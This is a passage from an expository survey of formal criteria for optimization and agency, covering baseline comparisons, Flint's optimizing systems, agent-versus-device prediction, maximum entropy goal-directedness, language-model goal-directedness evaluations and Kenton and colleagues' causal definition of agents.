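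The comparison can give the wrong answer even when we know exactly what to remove. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) argues against definitions that say a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be with the system absent or randomly scrambled. Without a cap, the water in a bottle may end up anywhere, so such a definition implies that the cap optimizes for keeping the water in.

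*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, also by Filan, describes the opposite error using an idea from moral philosophy. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of their own accord, but someone else was ready to make them do it otherwise. We can adapt the airport drive by adding a second friend who follows in another car, ready to take over if anything goes wrong. If we remove the first friend, Yudkowsky still catches his flight. By this comparison, the first friend achieved nothing, even though their driving was as purposeful as before.

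The reader who gave the example of the hill also suggested comparing what happened with the average over all possible trajectories, where a trajectory is the path the whole system takes through time. The drive to the airport is one of these trajectories, but so many others go elsewhere that it hardly affects the average. This comparison doesn't require finding the friend first or removing anyone. Vanessa Kosoy's measure similarly compares a policy with randomly chosen ones.

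But we still have to decide which trajectories are possible and how to weight them, and a broad choice makes a rock count as an optimizer again. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, observes that if we consider every way of arranging the atoms in a patch of ground, the vast majority of arrangements are a uniform haze of gas. Compared with that baseline, a rock stays in one piece far more than expected. If we allow only trajectories in which a working car keeps to the roads, the rock's advantage disappears, but then we have largely settled in advance what the driver controls. The reader accepted that a baseline remains, and thought that optimization only has meaning relative to some expectation.

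### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Flint looks at how a whole system responds to disturbances, rather than comparing an outcome with what might have happened without the agent. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it along the way. Mathematicians who study how systems change over time call such a target an attractor. The system includes both the thing being optimized and the thing that optimizes it, if there is one.

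A ball in a bowl satisfies this definition. The basin of attraction is every position inside the bowl, and the target is the bottom. Push the ball while it is rolling and it will still come to rest there. Throw it over the rim and it won't, but Flint requires only that the basin be larger than the target, and every basin has an edge. (His own ball rolls in a valley, with the same result.)

A room with a thermostat set to 20°C, connected to heating and air conditioning, ends up close to 20°C whether it starts at 12°C or 28°C, and it recovers if someone opens a window for ten minutes. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* used this example to argue that the drive to the airport isn't strange. We can't predict when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but we can predict the temperature. The room's basin also has an edge, because on a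 cold enough night the heating can't keep up.

A rock on a beach fails this test because, although it holds together, its parts wouldn't come together from a wide range of other arrangements. The bottle cap fails for the same reason, since water outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in. Flint also excludes a table of moving billiard balls, which come to rest in different places if we nudge one of them, and a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. He includes a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, and a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If we overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result.

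Systems can meet the definition to different degrees, which Flint describes along three dimensions. *Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. A barrier halfway down the slope stops a rolling ball, but a robot in the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot move the ball uphill, and turning the dial slightly gives the thermostat a new target temperature, but no tiny change to a bowl makes the ball settle on the rim. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but we can't separate the tree into two such parts.

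These distinctions matter because the basic definition is very permissive. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, accepts that anything with an attractor is an optimizer, and adds that the more interesting optimizers are agents. Flint likewise treats agents with goals as a small subset of optimizing systems, which excludes the tree. Anyone who used the definition unchanged as a criterion of agency would have to count a ball in a bowl as an agent. Flint and the wiki page avoid this because they distinguish optimization from agency.

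The definition is also too strict in places. One reader of Flint's post described a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve by solving for the point where the slope is zero. This is optimization in the ordinary sense, but it involves no gradual approach to a target that could be disturbed. Demski similarly objects that the definition suits a goal such as being president, which a system can keep returning to, better than a goal with a date, such as becoming president in 2030. He is also suspicious of relying so heavily on disturbances that may never happen.

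### What an observer needs to know first

Suppose a visitor to the city sees only one drive to the airport. That one outcome is enough evidence for Yudkowsky's measure if the visitor already knows what the driver wants and has a baseline. If the baseline is what would have happened without the driver, the visitor must also identify the driver. If it is an average over possible trajectories, the visitor doesn't need to identify the driver but does need a list of the trajectories and their weights.

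Flint's definition doesn't require knowing the driver's preferences, because the target is wherever the system settles. But the visitor needs to know what the car would have done from other starting points, after a wrong turn, or with the main road closed, and one uneventful drive doesn't show this. The visitor also has to decide what counts as part of the system, since a driver who can find the way around roadworks depends on street signs, and perhaps on a phone network far outside the city.

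Flint's approach doesn't entirely avoid a baseline either, because the target has to be small compared with the basin, and judging that requires a way to measure size. Without the size requirement, a system that avoids just one of its million possible configurations would qualify. Flint relies on such a measure when he considers the universe as a whole, which drifts towards disorder. He counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system at most, because nearly all of its possible configurations are already disordered.

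Once we can measure the sizes of the basin and the target, we can use the definition to measure optimization in bits. If the thermostat can bring the room from anywhere in a range of 32 degrees to within half a degree of its setting, the target takes up 1/32 of the basin. That is 5 bits if we weight every starting temperature in the range equally. The number depends on how we choose to weight the temperatures, but calculating it doesn't require us to imagine the room without its thermostat.

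The drawback of Flint's approach is that it doesn't identify which part of the room is the agent. Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the income would stop without it. Flint treats the person and the economy together as an optimizing system, and compares asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He proposes dropping the idea of an optimizer and keeping only that of an optimizing system.

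Demski reads Flint as offering a partial way to tell an optimizer from its surroundings. Where that division makes sense, the optimizer should be the region where a very small disturbance can throw the whole system off course. This fits the robot, which may stop working if we flip a single bit of its memory, while moving the ball a few inches makes no difference. But a small clot in the wrong vessel of the liver could end a person's career, so the test also picks out parts that an agent depends on but that don't steer it. Looking back on the bottle cap example, Filan wrote that his research rests on the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. If he is right, comparing outcomes won't be enough to identify the part that steers, however well we choose the baseline.

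## Prediction: goals explain the behaviour better than a mechanism does

In response to the coin that "wanted" its own series of heads and tails, Yudkowsky required that a goal shorten our description of what happens, but he didn't specify what the description has to be shorter than. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a mechanism. They describe the candidate both as a *device*, which responds to its inputs by a rule, and as an agent, which pursues a goal, then ask which description better predicts what the candidate did.

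Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

### Two families of hypotheses

Suppose the candidate receives an input and produces an output at each step. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives probabilities for the next output based on everything that has happened so far. An agent hypothesis is a utility function. The observer gets predictions from it by working out the best action at each step and assuming that the agent takes it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the agent's error rate.

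There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so the observer averages over each family. The result is called a *mixture*:

M(device) = sum over rules of (weight of the rule × probability of the behaviour under that rule)

M(agent) = sum over goals of (weight of the goal × probability of the behaviour under that goal)

The weights are prior probabilities and add up to 1 within each family. Orseau and colleagues give each family a prior probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule gives:

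P(agent, given the behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Here is an invented example. Something makes eight moves through a winding maze, choosing among four directions each time. We think it might be heading for any of 16 places, all equally likely. For one of them, every move it made was the only best one. An agent takes the best move with probability 0.9, and no other goal fits the path nearly as well. We compare this with a device that moves at random:

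- goal: 0.9⁸ / 16 ≈ 0.027
- random movement: 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.000015

The goal hypothesis makes the path about 1,800 times as probable, so the probability that this is an agent is over 0.999.

A rule that lists all eight moves would fit the path as well as the goal does, but there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such lists, and before seeing the path we had no reason to favour this one. If a device follows its list with probability 0.9 at each step, this hypothesis scores 0.9⁸ / 65,536, or about 0.0000066, which is lower than the score for random movement. The same penalty applies to a goal written to fit the path, such as "make exactly these eight moves". The method therefore still allows the history functions that let any system count as maximising utility, but each is one of so many that it gets almost no weight.

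Now suppose that the path is a straight line to the right. "Always go right" is one of only four such rules, and if the device also follows its rule with probability 0.9, we get:

- rule: 0.9⁸ / 4 ≈ 0.11
- goal: 0.9⁸ / 16 ≈ 0.027

The odds favour the rule by four to one, so the probability that the candidate is an agent is 0.2. A longer straight line would leave the odds unchanged, because both hypotheses predict every further step equally well. If the candidate turns where the goal requires it, the odds shift by a factor of 27, because the goal hypothesis gives that move a probability of 0.9, while the rule gives it a third of the remaining 0.1. The odds then favour the goal by almost seven to one.

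### Triangles and balloons

In the simulated world of walls and balloons, the observer's devices can sense only what is in the next square and which way they last moved. Six kinds of square and four directions make 24 situations. A deterministic rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, which gives 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion. The devices can also make errors. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon, each weighted 1/4. Since the observer doesn't know how competent an agent is, the calculation averages over every error rate from 0 to 1.

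Each result below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the path. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
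| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Towards one balloon, then off to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

In every case except the random path, the probability of the favoured description rounds to 1. The blue balloon case is encouraging because the goal explained the triangle's path better than the devices did, even though the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed to reach a balloon that was hard to get to.

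The random path got a probability of 0.92 for being a device, even though neither description predicts it well. Giving each direction a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than both mixtures. The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so one of them can be high even when neither family explains the candidate.

### What goes on the lists

The triangle that changed its mind shows how much the verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. For this path only, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. This addition is sensible, since people do change their minds. But with agents that keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the same path is classified as a device rather than an agent.

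The path along the walls raises a similar doubt. Orseau and colleagues say that the triangle might appear to want to avoid walls, but that it seems less like an agent once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the calculation compared a good mechanical description with the theory that the triangle was trying to reach a balloon, which nobody would have believed anyway. The devices were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't sense a balloon from a distance. In an open room, a reflex that always moved towards magenta might have explained the second path just as well as the goal did.

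This matters most for a competent system whose goal isn't on the list. Suppose the candidate in the invented maze walks perfectly to a seventeenth place that we didn't think of, and each listed goal fits three of its eight moves. Each of the other five moves then has a probability of 0.1/3, so the goal mixture gives the path a probability of 0.9³ × (0.1/3)⁵, or about 0.00000003. Random movement gives it a probability about 500 times higher, so we would conclude that a flawless navigator was moving at random. Averaging over error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, softens this mistake because the mixture then includes agents that err most of the time. But the navigator would still look like an agent pursuing one of the listed goals very badly.

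One remedy is to list more goals. Even a very long list does little harm if it includes the right goal and the candidate keeps pursuing it for long enough. With a million equally likely goals, the right one contributes only 0.9⁸ / 1,000,000 to the probability of the eight-move path, which is less than the path's probability under random movement. But each further best move improves the goal's odds against random movement by a factor of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, so the goal is ahead by the 11th move.

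The most general version of this approach includes every hypothesis that a computer could run. Orseau and colleagues consider a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. But the devices then include a program that takes any goal, works out the best actions and performs them. Every agent is therefore also a device, and its description as a device is longer than its description as an agent only by the length of this planning program. The odds in favour of agency can therefore never rise above a fixed limit, however long the candidate pursues its goal.

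We can weaken this result by also penalising programs that take a long time to run, since planning is slow. But this penalty doesn't count the planning in the agent hypotheses, so everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal to compensate. They don't derive this correction, and an observer who chose a different one could reach a different conclusion.

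McGregor and colleagues question whether the two descriptions compete. In their framework, a mechanism and a goal are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. The thermostat switches on when it is cold, and this also keeps the room near its setting. Bayes' rule divides probability between mutually exclusive hypotheses, so "the probability that the thermostat is an agent" is a strange quantity if both descriptions are correct. Orseau and colleagues partly accept this, because they call the probability subjective and say it measures how much sense it makes to call something an agent. Their method is most convincing as a way to choose the more useful description given an observer's background knowledge.

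An observer must also be able to work out what a goal predicts. Demski's weak chess player, for example, can't calculate how likely a strong program's moves were, given the goal of winning.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take up the same idea but compare a goal's predictions with pure chance instead of with devices. They measure how much better the goal predicts the candidate's decisions. This requires knowing how an imperfect agent with that goal would behave, and they don't want to assume anything about its mistakes.

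*Entropy* is a measure of how random a distribution is. For each level of expected utility that the candidate could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it with the most entropy. Such a policy is exactly as good at pursuing the goal as that level requires, and otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, the probability of an action is proportional to

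exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. A negative β describes a candidate that tends to do the opposite of what the goal requires.

The score is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a candidate with policy π and a utility function U, it is:

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(action) − log(1 / number of options) ) ]

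Here *m* ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U, and *m*(action) is the probability that *m* gives to the candidate's action, given what the candidate knew at the time. The sum is over the candidate's decisions, and the expectation is over what happens when it follows π. So we find the level of competence that best predicts the candidate's actions, and measure how much better it predicts them than guessing does.

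MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. With β = ln 2, the formula gives the right action a probability of 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. The score is then:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

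A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to this can make the score negative in such cases.

The measure has three proven properties. First, multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would score as more goal-directed when we counted the cheese as 2 instead of 1. Letting β vary prevents this, because doubling the utilities halves the best β. Second, the score lies between 0 and the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. It reaches the maximum when the candidate follows the unique best policy (or the unique worst one). Third, the score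 is 0 if the candidate's decisions can't affect the utility.

The second property means that the score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, and a bigger problem can provide more evidence. A perfect mouse that faces ten such choices scores 6.9, although it doesn't want the cheese ten times as much. So we can't rank two candidates by their scores on problems of different sizes.

MEG compares behaviour with chance, so it doesn't measure whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does, and it can't distinguish agents from simple reflexes. A thermostat that can either heat or not heat, and always does whichever keeps the room near its setting, scores 0.69 per decision, exactly like the perfect mouse. If the only best route to a goal is eight squares straight right, something that always moves right gets the maximum score of 8 × ln 4 ≈ 11.1, even if it would have kept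 moving right into a wall. A rock correctly scores 0, provided that it is modelled as having only one option.

### A cliff in the wind

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The candidate starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, the wind pushes it one extra square up with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10 points, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

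They first took policies that make more and more random moves. As the share of random moves rose from 0.1 to 0.5, MEG for the true goal fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and at 0.9 it was close to 0. They then took the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares:

| Squares in the goal | True goal known | Goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

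The middle column mostly falls because a bigger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that anyone was trying. (It rises slightly at the end, which doesn't fit this explanation.)

The last column gives the score when the observer doesn't know the candidate's goal. MEG is then the highest score for any utility function in some class. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to represent utility functions over the squares, and adjusted the network and β together to predict the candidate as well as possible. The score stays high when the goal region grows, because the candidate always heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks as if it is determined to reach only those squares, which is a narrower goal than the one it was built for.

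This search doesn't necessarily recover the candidate's real goal. With one random move in ten, the true goal scores 2.4, while the best goal the network found scores 26.1. One likely reason is that a maximum-entropy policy makes fewer mistakes where they do more harm, whereas these candidates made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, as if falling mattered little to them. The search can also miss good explanations. In the first row of the table, the goal it finds scores lower than the true goal, and MacDermott and colleagues guarantee only a lower bound when the utility function is a neural network.

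### Goals over what?

Even when the goal is unknown, the observer has to choose which variables it can be about. If the utility function can depend on the candidate's own actions, the history function is allowed again and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the squares of the grid. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They also acknowledge that a candidate's score may be misleadingly low if it competently pursues something that nobody thought to measure.

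An observer can sometimes test for a nearer goal instead of a distant one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a candidate can affect a target only through intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. For example, if it can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, evidence of a goal for next week will also show up as evidence of a goal for tomorrow. The observer therefore doesn't have to guess how far ahead the candidate is looking, but may mistake an intermediate step for the final aim.

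Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem of missing evidence with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so systematic search and aimless wandering both score 0. They also ask what it would mean to want the cheese. The mouse might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and it will behave the same way in each case until somebody swaps the cheese for something else. They add a case in which two mice compete for the same cheese. What each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

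Not knowing which cheese the mouse wants is a smaller problem than it seems, at least for a criterion of agency. If three goals predict the behaviour equally well, we still have good evidence that the mouse has a goal, even though we don't know which one. The empty maze is a more serious problem. MacDermott and colleagues would say that a score of 0 means a lack of evidence, not a lack of goals. That is reasonable, but it means that their measure can never show that something isn't an agent.

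### Language models

A low score can also mean that the candidate isn't good enough at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure a model against what it could have achieved had it fully used its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To find out how well the model can measure, the experimenters also ask it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated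 builder's average 17 cm and the model's average 16.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. No model was clearly using its full ability on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of the particular task.

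This separates effort from ability only if the model uses its full ability on the simple tasks, an assumption the paper states. A model that held back equally on every task would seem to have little ability and would be scored as using all of it. Everitt and colleagues also assess only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that skips measurements could be competently pursuing brevity.

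In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed something like an unlisted goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to an exit, and compared its moves with the best ones. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time.

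With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the exit and the key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key. An observer whose only hypothesis is that the model wants to reach the exit has to treat these detours as noise, even though they are quite predictable. The hypothesis that it likes keys predicts them better, but so does the hypothesis that it moves towards keys by reflex, and we can't tell from these results which is right.

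Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the model's position and the exit's position from its internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be right on the model's map, and an observer who assumes the map is accurate will underestimate how goal-directed the model is.

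One way to allow for this is to ask the model what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its choices in decision problems. The probabilities that models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, particularly for the most capable models, though decision problems are only a small part of what people use language models for.

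That work tests whether the attributed beliefs predict what a model will do in *new* circumstances, which is more demanding than fitting behaviour already observed. MEG covers only the situations that the candidate actually gets into. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference at the first step takes them to different parts of the grid. A mouse that has only ever found cheese in the top right corner may want cheese, or may just go to that corner. Both hypotheses predict its behaviour perfectly as long as the cheese stays there.

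## Causation: the system would act differently if its actions had other effects

If we move the cheese, we can find out whether the mouse wants it or just goes to the corner. Kenton and colleagues base a criterion on experiments of this kind. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

The definition builds on Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. A firm charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would charge a different one. The rock that happens to fit the pipe also gets the best possible result, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake this rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They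 add that the method is of little use when a candidate makes a single choice between left and right, because no goal can describe that choice more briefly than stating it.

### Mechanism variables

A *causal graph* consists of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. For the mouse on ice, let D be the direction the mouse chooses, X the square it lands on, and U whether it gets the cheese. The graph is D → X → U. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. An experimenter who lifts the mouse into the right-hand square changes its chance of getting the cheese but not the direction it had chosen, so the graph has an arrow from X to U but none from X to D.

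The same graph would describe a marble that somebody rolls to the right. To distinguish the mouse from the marble, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the iciness of the floor, given by the probability *p* that the mouse lands on the side it chose. The mechanism of U is the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

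An agent's policy depends on the mechanisms that determine what its actions lead to. Agents therefore violate the assumption, common among researchers who use causal models, that mechanisms are independent and changing one leaves the others alone. The assumption does hold for altitude and air temperature, because temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however high its mountains are.

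We can test for this only if the candidate has a chance to find out what has changed. Suppose we put the mouse in the grid once a day and it learns only between days. We intervene on a mechanism by making the same change every day, such as sanding the ice, and we record the mouse's policy once the policy has settled. An intervention on an ordinary variable is a change made on a single day, such as lifting the mouse into the other square, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

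### The mouse, one experiment at a time

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every pair of variables, including the mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change the first and see whether the second responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Check which arrows between mechanisms are *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds when W can no longer affect anything else, but stops responding when V can no longer affect anything.
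3. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). We can now change the ice and the cheese one at a time:

| *p* (lands where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
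|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

The second row shows the mouse's policy responding to the cheese, and the third shows it responding to the ice, which is now so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. We therefore draw an arrow to the policy from each of the other two mechanisms. The last row shows that a change can be too small to reveal whether the policy responds.

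Next, we check the arrow from the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut off there. If we carry the mouse to a random square every day regardless of its choice, its policy stops responding to where the cheese is, because its direction no longer matters. This arrow is terminal. For the arrow from the ice, we give the mouse cheese on nine days out of ten wherever it lands. Slipping then makes no difference to whether it gets cheese, so it stops adapting to the ice, and this arrow is not terminal. The procedure labels the direction a decision, the cheese a utility and the square neither, because the mouse cares about the square only as a way to get cheese.

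A mouse that always went right out of habit would behave the same way in the first row, but its policy would have no incoming arrows, so the procedure would find no agent.

The criterion also handles several cases that are difficult for comparisons with a baseline. A bottle cap would keep its shape whatever effect that shape had on the water. A person's liver would work the same way however its functioning affected the person's income. The friend who drives to the airport would take different turns if the roads led elsewhere, even with a second friend following as a backup, unless the first friend was relying on the backup.

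However, we can't tell from the labels whether the mouse wants more cheese or less. A mouse that feared cheese would also change direction whenever the cheese or the ice changed enough to matter, and the graph would be the same.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph, with every decision and utility assigned to the right agent, under five assumptions:

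1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. Whatever we change, every agent responds in the way that maximises its expected utility, given what the others do.
3. An agent that is indifferent between policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
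5. We can make any variable depend on its causes by any deterministic rule we like.

The theorem therefore starts with a system made up of ideal agents and shows that the experiments would find them. It can't show that everything the procedure finds deserves to be called an agent, because the fourth assumption excludes things that only look like agents. Without all the assumptions, the procedure can still find a decision, possibly along with some false positives, if the graph includes something the agent is trying to affect and cares about enough, and if we can change the agent's best policy in a way it can respond to.

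Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure counts them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent. In one example, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility, roughly as when someone does favours in the hope that others will return them. The procedure labels the first agent's decision as chance. The shared-utility case matters for companies and other groups, where it is often unclear how many agents there are. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies agency in groups using mechanism variables, which can represent the parameters of a model such as a neural network.

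Even as a thought experiment, the procedure can expose a mistake. An earlier proposal for recommender systems tried to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. The system would choose content based on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than the clicks it actually got. But developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people's opinions shifted differently in response to what they were shown, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. By this criterion, the system would be trying to influence opinions. The original graph didn't show this because it left out the mechanisms.

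### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooling unit. The old thermostat still switches the unit on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the new effect of its actions, so it isn't an agent by this criterion, as Jonas and Dretske maintained. It can cope with an open window because that changes the temperature but not the effect of the thermostat's actions.

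If the designers had known about the cooling unit, however, they would have built a thermostat that switches on when the room is hot. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. When a reader asked about the spinal reflex, they replied similarly that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution.

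Roman Leventov, another reader, objected that most people think of agents as physical objects, and that a device combined with its own history is a strange candidate. A bigger problem is that almost every manufactured object would qualify if we counted its creation process as part of the system. If bottles had wider necks, somebody would have designed wider caps. Including the creation process therefore doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a bottle cap, because in both cases the designers adapt, and any system that includes them will contain an agent.

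Kenton and colleagues would like to define "proper agents", agents in their own right that don't just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. They think a human would qualify, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but that an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. They describe these ideas as half-developed.

Another approach is to measure how a system adapts. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly it adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes it can adapt to. They point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. The thermostat scores zero over an afternoon. It scores higher over the years in which a company redesigns its products, but the redesigned product is a different thermostat.

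### Systems that have stopped learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions, and developers often freeze its policy when training ends. After that, the policy stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the trained policy. They suggest including the process that created the system when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour. That may be a sensible way to predict what a system will pursue, but it doesn't show whether the finished system can find a new way to pursue it.

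It is also unclear what counts as the policy. Suppose a network with frozen weights can see the whole grid and has learned to move towards cheese wherever it is. If we move the cheese from right to left, the network goes left. Its policy has changed if we describe it as "go right", but not if we describe it as "go where the cheese is". The same problem arises when someone explains the new rules of a game in a prompt and a language model plays differently without any change to its weights.

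If we describe policies as broadly as McGregor and colleagues do, nothing counts as adapting. Even a person's policy never changes, because it already specifies how they would respond to anything they might learn. To avoid this, we have to divide time into episodes and let the policy change only between them.

In an example by Kenton and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. Its choice in the second round depends on which arm it tried in the first and what that arm paid, and the payment depends on how generous the machine is. If we remove the first round's choice and payment from the graph and merge each mechanism with its counterpart in the second round, the graph has an arrow from the machine's generosity to the program's policy. The choice of arm is a decision and the payment is a utility.

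Treating a situation as a repeated game gives us a principled way to find the mechanisms, but we still have to choose what counts as an episode. A language model can adapt from one episode to the next if each message is an episode, but not if each conversation is an episode and the model keeps no memory between conversations.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts the causal definition but counts adaptation that leaves the weights unchanged. On this definition, a system has *functional agency* if it acts towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes, so that its performance holds up or improves. Functional agency comes in degrees. A language model adapts to its context, some robotic grippers update their policies when a finger becomes less responsive, and a human can abandon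 a whole strategy. A thermostat does none of this, and the paper excludes it without considering who designed it.

This ranking is based on argument and existing literature rather than on measurements of the systems. But the requirement about performance is an improvement, because once we have said what the objective is, it distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that fears it. The requirement to represent outcomes is harder to apply, because behaviour alone may not reveal whether a system represents them.

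### Different variables, different verdicts

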